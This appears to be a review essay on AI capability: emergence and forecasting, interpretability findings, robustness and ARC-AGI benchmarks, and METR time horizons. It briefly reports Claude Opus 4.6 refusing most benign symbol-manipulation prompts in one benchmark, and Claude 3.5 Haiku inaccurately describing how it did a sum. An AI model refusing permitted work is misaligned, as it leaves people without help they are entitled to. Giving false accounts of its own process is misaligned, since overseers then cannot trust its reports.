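How sudden a change is doesn't determine how easy it is to forecast. Water freezes suddenly but predictably, and share prices are often hard to forecast even when they change gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend forecasting from continuous measures or using enough test questions to detect very low success rates. Suppose two models get 50% and 75% of tokens right, so that they answer 0.1% and 5.6% of ten-token questions correctly. A straight line through their scores on whole questions predicts 11% for the next model. If the error per token halves again, from 25% to 12.5%, the next model will get 26%.

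A task with more parts also needs a larger model. Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, calculate that if the error on each part falls in proportion to scale to the power −α, getting all k parts right as reliably as one part takes k^(1/α) times the scale. With ten parts and α = 0.5, it takes 100 times the scale. They also tested a small panel of recent models on a task with several required parts. The exact score was near zero for every model but one, while a graded score rose smoothly across the panel. One success is weak evidence for the formula, but the choice of score evidently still affects how suddenly abilities seem to appear in recent models.

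Another approach is to train a small model directly on the task. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Snell and colleagues in which this made some abilities appear in smaller models. Those models may have had enough capacity but seen too few relevant examples in pretraining. All these methods work only for tasks that somebody has thought of, and Wei and colleagues pointed out that people probably don't know all the tasks language models can already do.

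Even a smooth, predictable improvement can have sudden practical effects. Edit distance is useful for forecasting, but somebody who needs a correct sum or a working program needs the whole answer to be right. An attack on a computer network that takes ten consecutive steps fails if any step fails. In the table above, a modest improvement at each step takes the attacker from occasional to regular success.

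The software around a model can have the same effect without any change in the model. Suppose an agent gets each step right 80% of the time, detects its failures and can retry each failed step once. If retries also succeed 80% of the time, its success rate rises from 80% to 96% per step, and from 11% to 66% over ten steps.

### Testing before building a larger model

A score of zero on a dangerous task gives a developer little reassurance about the next model. If a model fails all 100 attempts at a ten-step task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. A model that gets 70% of the individual steps right would succeed about that often, and a successor that got 95% of them right would complete the task 60% of the time. Testers should therefore score each step as well as the final result, and make enough attempts to detect rare successes.

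They should also train the current model a little on the task, or on a safe substitute, in case the model is closer to having the ability than prompting suggests. Techniques that fail on small models still need testing on large ones. In Wei and colleagues' examples, asking LaMDA for a chain of thought improved its answers to maths problems only at 68 billion parameters.

Developers who can afford several small training runs should record how many succeed as well as the average score. A single failure may be bad luck. The large model will be trained only once, so chance will affect its result too, and a forecast about it should be a probability. Zhao recommends checking whether an apparent jump still appears when the metric, prompt or group of questions changes. The same checks are useful when an ability seems to be absent.

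Forecasts can't replace tests of the larger model itself, and those tests can begin before training ends. Du and colleagues saved a copy of each of their main models about every 43 billion tokens, or roughly 70 times in a run of 3 trillion. A developer who tested such copies for dangerous abilities could notice a sharp rise in those abilities partway through training and decide whether to continue the run.

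## What trained networks have been found to contain

To find out whether a network has stored cases or learned a general procedure, researchers try to interpret its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The most complete results come from small networks trained on tasks whose rules are fully known.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of those right, but it did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump from memorising to generalising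 "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the final network adds. It turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. This places the numbers around a circle, so going past 113 brings the sum back to the start and takes care of the remainder. The network combines the two angles using identities from school trigonometry:

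cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

It then scores every possible answer c using

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

The network does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results. One value would not separate the answers well. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and that wrong answer scores about 1.4.

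Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies made its predictions much worse, while removing everything except those five cut the loss by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in its hidden layer with simple formulas in sines and cosines, and accuracy didn't change. Their account therefore explains nearly everything this network does. Gradient descent had clearly turned the training examples into an algorithm that also works on examples outside the training data.

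The same analysis explains the sudden jump. The network memorised answers for the first 1,400 passes. The circle procedure gradually formed between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, but accuracy on new pairs stayed low and jumped only when the network discarded its memorised answers. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, which favoured the circle procedure because it needs smaller parameters than the memorised table. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks never grokked. Nanda and colleagues could see the gradual progress only because they already knew the final algorithm, and they had no general way to predict when a jump would occur.

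Other networks learn other procedures for the same sums, and *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) notes that one network can contain several at once. Networks trained to multiply modulo 113 at first seemed to have no tidy procedure, because they used a messy spread of frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the wrong choice of mathematical description. Modulo 113, every number except zero is a power of one fixed number, and the networks had learned to multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Failing to find an algorithm in a network is therefore weak evidence that it has none.

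### A board nobody showed the network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. To know which moves are legal, a player has to know the colour of the discs all over the board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. They then picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained a copy without any games that began with it. The copy's error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain its accuracy.

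Li and colleagues also trained probes, small models that predict a particular fact from a network's activations. The best probe classified squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for a network with random parameters. But a probe can detect information that the network never uses, so they stopped Othello-GPT partway through its calculation, adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed one square changed, and let the calculation continue. The predicted moves then averaged 0.12 errors per position against the altered board, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach.

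This is strong evidence that Othello-GPT has a world model, an internal representation of the state and rules of what the data describe, and that it uses this model to choose moves. Linear probes, which use only a weighted sum of the activations, did badly at first, so the board seemed to be stored in a complicated form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) got linear probes to work by labelling discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

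### Good directions from a bad map

A network can also perform well with a poor model of its world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game like Connect Four with 1,000 rows. A program that ignores the board and drops its disc into a random column would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Checking whether a network's next move is legal can therefore be a very weak test of its world model.

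Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan. A network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new trips, and nearly all its turns were legal. A probe could usually identify the intersection it had reached. But when two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same onward directions should be possible from both. On a measure of this consistency, the network scored 0.10 out of 1.

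They also reconstructed the street map implied by another network's routes. It contained streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one. So occasional random errors in following a correct map don't explain the network's false streets.

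The bad map led to failures when the route changed. Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the networks' turns with other legal turns that still left a way to reach the destination. With 1% of turns replaced, the share of valid trips from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 69%, and with 10% replaced it fell to 8%. A network trained on random wandering still completed 97% of its trips when half the turns were replaced. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because an equally large network trained on nearly shortest routes also broke down. The network trained on random wandering had seen many more ways of moving around the city, though its map was also incoherent.

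### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran a similar test on planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems, and it predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. A network that had already learned Newton's law should find this easy, because the force is a simple function of the two masses and the distance between them:

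F = Gm₁m₂/r².

The network's predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits the data, to find the law that the predictions implied. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When they applied the same method to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they got Newton's law every time.

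The test is harsh in one respect, because the force on a planet depends on the planet's own mass, but the orbits contain little information about that mass. A light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same path around the sun. This doesn't fully explain the network's errors, since three of the five formulas leave out distance. The test also measures how the network learns a new task, and Vafa and colleagues did not alter its internal representations as Li's team had done with Othello-GPT.

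Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The tokens for neighbouring bins start out unrelated, so the network must learn from data that the bins are close together. It had learned this only roughly, and a network without accurate distances can't calculate a force that depends on distance. In small experiments with waves instead of orbits, a network with ten times as many bins needed about 14 times as much data to learn their layout equally well.

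Using ordinary coordinates instead of tokens removed this problem but let small errors build up from one prediction to the next. Adding noise to the training inputs made the network much more stable. It then predicted orbits as Kepler might have, by fitting an ellipse to all the positions it had seen and continuing the curve. To get something closer to Newton, Liu and colleagues let the network see only the most recent positions. If the time step Δt is short, two positions and the sun's pull determine the next one:

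next ≈ 2 × current − previous − (GM/r³) × current × Δt².

In a circular orbit of radius 1 with GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, a planet that has just moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) would next reach (1.020, 0.199) if it continued in a straight line. The sun's pull subtracts 0.040 from the first coordinate, so the planet's correct next position is (0.980, 0.199). When given so little of the path to extend, the network did learn internal representations of the force.

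So the earlier failure was not a general limit on transformers or regression. Liu and colleagues stress that their changes are simple and contain little information about the law, but they knew which law they were looking for and could try different settings until it appeared. A scientist studying an unknown system wouldn't know how much of the past to hide from the network, or whether hiding it would help.

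### Fractured understanding

Freeborn reaches a similar conclusion from Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. He fitted one model that predicted positions in the sky directly from dates. It captured real patterns, including the loops in which Mars seems to move backwards, but it contained nothing about the shape of the orbit. In a second model, the learned quantities were properties of an ellipse, and fixed geometry converted them into positions. This gave a period of 687.05 days and an eccentricity, which measures how far an ellipse is from a circle, of 0.096, compared with modern values of about 687 days and 0.093. Freeborn had built in the ellipse, so the fit did not show that the orbit is elliptical.

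According to Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, deep networks often understand their subjects, in the sense that their internal models track real regularities and support prediction, but this understanding is usually a patchwork. Each piece works in its own region, the pieces use variables that a scientist wouldn't choose, and few general principles connect them. He thinks patchworks are common because a flexible network can fit its data in many ways, and training rewards low error whether or not the fit is unified.

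If Freeborn is right, success in one area is weak evidence about another. Once the addition network has grokked, a few correct sums are good evidence about the rest because the same procedure produces them all, but a patchwork has no such shared procedure. The taxi and orbit results fit his hypothesis well, but they are only a handful of examples for a claim about what is typical. The addition network also began with something like a patchwork and replaced it with a single rule after more training.

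### Inside language models

Large language models are harder to examine because they do many tasks at once, and nobody can write down all the rules they should have learned. Arithmetic is an exception. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) found in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models solve simple sums with what they call a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to rough patterns in the numbers and make certain answers more likely. One neuron, for instance, promotes results between 4 and 6, though not exclusively. The ten numbers it promotes most include three ways of writing 5, but also 948 and 324.

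Together, these crude rules can produce an exact answer. If some neurons boost answers from 80 to 89 and others boost answers ending in 5, only 85 gets both boosts. Nikankin and colleagues tested their account by switching off the neurons for particular heuristics, which reduced accuracy on the sums where those heuristics applied. The heuristics explained most of the models' accuracy on these prompts. The study covered only numbers small enough to fit in a single token. A model writing out a long calculation in its chain of thought might work differently.

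Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported a similar division of labour in March 2025. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al.) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku calculated 36 + 59. One path estimated the size of the answer while another worked out that it must end in 5. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the standard method of carrying the one, which shows that a model's explanation of its method can be wrong even when its answer is right.

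Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model began the line, its activations already represented "rabbit", the word it would end with. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they added a representation of "green", it wrote a line ending in "green". This is good evidence that a model trained to predict one token at a time can choose a word in advance and write a line that leads to it. However, the tracing method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations left out much of the computation.

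In a more recent Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) look for representations that many tasks might share. They argue that language models have something like the brain's global workspace. In the neuroscience theory they borrow, a small part of the brain's activity is available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while the rest runs automatically. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives adjusting one's posture as an example of automatic activity.

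*Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) describes the main tool, a "Jacobian lens", which measures how each internal activation affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts. This identifies concepts that the model is ready to put into words, even if it never does. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) places these concepts in a band of intermediate layers. This commentary isn't a fully independent check, because Dehaene and Naccache exchanged several rounds of comments with one of the Anthropic report's authors, and Anthropic's team changed the report partly in response.

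The lens measures influence on the output, so it provides better evidence than a probe, which only reads information. But averaging across contexts can hide an effect that depends on context. If an activation makes "rabbit" more likely in half the contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero. A workspace that serves many kinds of reasoning would count against the idea that language models are nothing but separate heuristics, but it would leave most of the model unexplained, since Gurnee and colleagues report that most of the processing happens outside it.

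### From one mechanism to the rest

These discoveries don't give a reliable estimate of how much of a language model's ability comes from general procedures. Researchers choose tasks they have a chance of decoding, and they are more likely to publish explanations that work. Nanda and colleagues needed extensive manual work to explain one small network that did one kind of sum, and they expected larger models to use more and larger mechanisms. The unexplained part of a language model could contain many more algorithms, many more heuristics, or both.

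Finding a world model in a network also doesn't show how well the network will handle unfamiliar situations. Li and colleagues trained one version of Othello-GPT on random games and another on championship games. In a 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues tested both versions by forcing them to continue from unusual moves. The version trained on random games still played almost perfectly, but the championship version failed immediately, even though probes could read much of the board from its activations too.

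Even training on random games doesn't guarantee that a network will use the board in other tasks. In a 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues gave a transformer new tasks in which the right answer depended only on the board, and checked whether it gave the same answer for different games that had reached the same position. After training on 20 million Othello games, it scored 0.70 out of 1, while a network with no Othello training scored 0.71. When other networks learned to reconstruct the board, their reconstructions often had some discs wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves, so the networks had kept the information needed to predict the next move and lost some of the rest.

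## Tests that alter familiar problems or pose new ones

Researchers have explained only a few of neural networks' abilities by looking inside them, but anyone can test how a whole model behaves. If a language model solves problems by matching them to similar ones in its training data, its score should fall when someone changes the names and numbers, and fall further when the problems are unlike anything in that data. A model that has learned how to solve the problems should keep its score. CLadder applied the same logic to causal questions by using nonsense words.

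A score can also fall because the altered problem is harder or ambiguous, or because the testing software hinders the model. A steady score shows only that the model didn't depend on what the testers changed.

### Changed numbers and irrelevant clauses

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, into templates with changeable names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each question and tested 25 models. They also made harder versions with extra clauses that affect the answer, and versions with a clause that looks relevant but isn't. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

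| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra relevant clauses | An irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The drops from new names and numbers are weak evidence. A score of 87% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, so chance could explain many of the smaller drops. Critics argued that the original study used the wrong statistical test, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not significant under the critics' assumptions. Extra relevant clauses make a problem harder for anybody, so some decline is unsurprising when they are added.

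The irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Showing models eight worked solutions to other versions of the same question generally didn't help. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically.

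That conclusion is too broad. Some of the added clauses make the question ambiguous. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a careful person might also wonder whether to leave out the donated ones. The kiwi problem is not ambiguous, but the strongest model, o1-preview, still answered more than three quarters of the questions with added clauses correctly. The results show that the models of 2024 relied too much on the usual form of school problems, in which every number matters, and that stronger models relied on it less.

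### The Apple puzzles

A year later, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. It used four puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

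Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to near zero beyond a certain size, around eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their output limits. Even putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of a fundamental limit on the reasoning of current models.

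Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, attributed the failures to the limit on how much a model can write. But by Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, and a 64,000-token limit leaves room for twelve disks. He suggested that models cut their answers short before they reach the limit. This may happen with very long solutions, but Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, models typically made their first illegal move around move 40, which shortening the answer would not explain.

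All-or-nothing scoring could explain part of the collapse, since a model that gets 99% of moves right would solve the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time and the eight-disk puzzle only 8% of the time. But if the error rate were constant, the first mistake would come at about the same move on average, however many disks there were. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past 100 moves with ten disks and failed before move 50 with twelve, so compounding errors are probably not the whole explanation.

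The River Crossing results had a more serious flaw. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The original tests included puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which have no solution, and counted every attempt at them as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped those cases. They point out that most models already failed the three-pair puzzle, which takes only 11 crossings.

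Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable river crossings. The model reliably got 100 pairs across with a four-person boat. This takes nearly 200 trips, but it can be done by repeating a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. The model struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. On the Tower of Hanoi, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues kept each answer short by asking for a few moves at a time, and the model still failed at around eight disks. This is the best evidence that the original result partly reflected limits in reasoning.

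Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. He reports very high accuracy, though from only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data and that letting a model use tools doesn't improve its reasoning. They are right that reciting a textbook program shows little about how a model handles new problems. But many deployed systems can run code, so a model's failure to write out hundreds of moves without running code is a poor guide to what those systems can do.

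### Which failures remain

In July 2026, the journalist John Pavlus described his "intellectual whiplash" in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, after gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad came almost immediately after Apple's finding of a collapse. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a review by researchers at Caltech and Stanford, collects and classifies failures reported separately in earlier studies. Marcus, in *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, called the review evidence that language models "aren't the right answer". He disclosed that Noah Goodman, a co-author of the review, had worked with him at his first startup.

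The review doesn't support such a strong conclusion. It explicitly leaves open whether language models reason as people do, and some of its studies date from 2021 to 2024. A list of failures also doesn't show how often the best current models fail. Newer tests measure this, and the results depend on how the problems are changed.

The strongest models now do well on most problems whose form has been changed. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered maths problems in 13 ways, such as distorting the syntax or encoding the text visually. GPT-5.4's score fell by only 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%, while some openly available models fell to zero on particular changes. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 52%, largely because it refused to process most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. The scores alone do not distinguish such refusals from inability.

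*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that keyboard errors still reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy by about 15 percentage points on average when it used a chain of thought, a larger drop than without one. The drop was largest on school maths. The samples had only 100 questions, so the exact size of the average drop is uncertain.

Altered versions of familiar puzzles were still hard for language models in late 2025. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested models on such puzzles, where a model may repeat the answer to the original. ChatGPT solved 30% of 149 puzzles without a chain of thought and 60% with one. Extra reasoning can therefore override a remembered answer, but at that time it often didn't.

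Misleading context can still greatly lower a model's scores. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (September 2026) tested models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on science problems spread over several turns of conversation, and introduced disturbances such as confusing correlation with causation or applying pressure from an authority. One kind of disturbance cut one of Claude Opus 5's scores from 93% to 32%, but another only from 96% to 93%. As in the kiwi problem, the model has to ignore something that looks relevant.

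Scores on long logic puzzles have changed fastest. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), models released before late 2024 solved almost none of 300 puzzles, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 27% with a chain of thought and at most one puzzle without one. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that in April three leading models solved none of 200 very hard sudokus and none of 200 hard mazes. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54% of the first 50 sudokus and 26% of the first 50 mazes, so the April scores did not prove a fundamental inability. Output limits still complicate these tests, since Opus 5.5 reached the limit on 14 of the 23 sudokus it missed.

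### Grids with a hidden rule

Altered problems test whether a model depends on familiar details, but the method for solving them is usually still familiar. The ARC-AGI series is meant to require new methods too. Chollet introduced the first version in 2019, in a paper that proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills rather than by how well it performs any one task. By that standard, a program that plays chess very well after millions of practice games may have little intelligence.

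Each task in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to fill in the largest hollow shape with red. The tasks require only basic ideas such as objects and simple geometry. Every task has its own rule, so memorising other tasks shouldn't help. People take about 30 seconds per task.

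*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation on the newest version of the test, describes how programs caught up. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the tasks by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Larger base models made little difference and still do badly. Scores finally rose with OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, and with test-time training, in which a network trains briefly on the examples in a new task before answering.

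The foundation takes this to mean that pretrained networks only retrieve and interpolate patterns, while reasoning models have some real ability to adapt. If so, making base models bigger would not have been enough. But developers also build reasoning models by adjusting a network's parameters, so the result is evidence against relying on pretraining alone, not against fitted functions in general.

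ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but combined several rules in each task. People need about five minutes per task. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026.

The foundation doubts that this rise reflects adaptability alone. Computers can check answers to these tasks, so a developer could have a model invent millions of similar tasks, solve them, and train on the correct solutions. The private test tasks would then be new only in their details. As evidence, the foundation cites a chain of thought in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta. ARC tasks use this colour code, but the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test.

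That shows the model had seen ARC material in training, but not that Google trained it on vast numbers of invented tasks, because the public tasks would have been enough to teach it the colours. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the series, gives the winning score in the 2025 competition as 24%. The foundation's paper adds that the winning team, from Nvidia, trained a small model partly on synthetic data, so practice on invented tasks evidently helps.

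### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment, as Pearl wanted a robot scientist to do. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers avoided resemblances to existing games and rejected games in which a player acting at random could win levels beyond the introductory one.

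The score measures efficiency as well as success. On each level, it compares the number of actions taken with the median for the people who finished that level. People can solve every game, but a typical person doesn't score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

The best model scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 when the test was released in March. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached either 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both GPT-6 Astra scores, which come from games the foundation has not published.

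ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same simple interface. After each action, it keeps only the notes the model saves and discards the rest of its reasoning. OpenAI also found that this harness dropped the oldest messages when a game's history grew too long. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's private reasoning between actions and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. OpenAI's products normally work this way. On the public games, these two changes raised the score of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 38.3%.

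Scores from the standard harness are fairer for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9% with the adapter beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness. Astra's comparable score is 62.7%. The higher score is more useful for judging what a system can do in practice. The adapter supplies memory but no rules or strategies for the games, so the model retains only its own earlier work. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

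Harnesses can contribute far more than memory, though. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to completing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Without knowing how far Nvidia tailored the harness to these games, it is hard to attribute the result to the model alone.

Astra's efficiency is the most impressive part of the result. With the adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. As it played, Astra invented a compact code for its notes on objects, rules and planned moves. These results are hard to reconcile with Chollet's 2017 claim that deep learning models stop making sense once inputs differ even slightly from their training data, unless Astra's training included very similar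 games.

Astra may have trained on similar games, since the test's format had been public for months and a game with a definite winning state is easy to practise on automatically. ARC Prize's report does not establish what Astra trained on. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the unpublished ones, either because it had been exposed to the public games or because the unpublished ones could be harder. The foundation calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

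### Telling general skill from broader coverage

Leading models scored close to zero soon after each of the last two versions of the ARC series appeared, then improved quickly once developers knew the format. This pattern seems to reflect coverage, meaning that models have learned more kinds of task without getting better at unfamiliar ones. But the low initial scores are partly by design, because ARC Prize builds each version to expose what current models can't do. The standard harness also lowered models' scores on ARC-AGI-3.

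A better test would start with a model whose parameters are fixed. People who haven't seen its scores would write tasks in several unrelated formats and keep those that untrained people can solve. The model would attempt them with the same harness it uses for ordinary work, alongside tasks in familiar formats that people find equally hard. If it scored 90% on the familiar formats and 85% on the new ones, that would be strong evidence of general skill. If its score on the new formats were 20% instead, broader coverage would be the better explanation, once the testers had ruled out refusals, output limits and faulty tasks.

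The testers could then train a copy of the model on one of the new formats and retest it on the others. If its scores improved only on the trained format, the training would have extended the copy's coverage. If its scores on the other formats improved about as much, the copy would have learned something more general. Some formats should have changing rules or unclear goals, because a model could pass every test made of puzzles with fixed rules and clear goals and still adapt poorly to problems that lack them.

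## What the strongest systems do, and how much of it regression explains

A system can be good at puzzles and still be unable to do a long piece of real work. Evidence about longer work comes from timed programming tasks, research mathematics and records from inside AI companies. The strongest systems do very well when a computer can check the result, and noticeably worse when success depends on judgement. These systems combine pretraining with reinforcement learning, written reasoning and software tools, so we can't tell from their achievements alone how much regression contributes.

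### Longer programming tasks

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled people to attempt over a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI systems then attempt each task six times. METR fits a curve to each system's results,

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β,

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The constant h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the curve predicts success half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the horizon describes how hard a task is. The systems themselves usually finish several times faster than people do.

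GPT-4, from March 2023, had a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes, according to Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these later values from METR's data file:

| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes |
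| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes |

Between the two Claude models, the 50% horizon more than doubled in about three months, while the 80% horizon rose by less than half. Marcus calls 50% success a low bar in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. The values for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.6, so its success rate improves only slowly as tasks get shorter. Extending the same curve puts its 99% horizon at about 20 seconds. METR would need many more very short tasks to measure that properly, so the figure only roughly indicates how far a 12-hour 50% horizon is from reliable work.

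Failures also cluster on particular tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The strongest systems are now too capable for this test to measure reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which makes it hard to put an upper limit on its time horizon. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. Human times for tasks that long are also uncertain. When METR (2026) updated its task collection in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the others.

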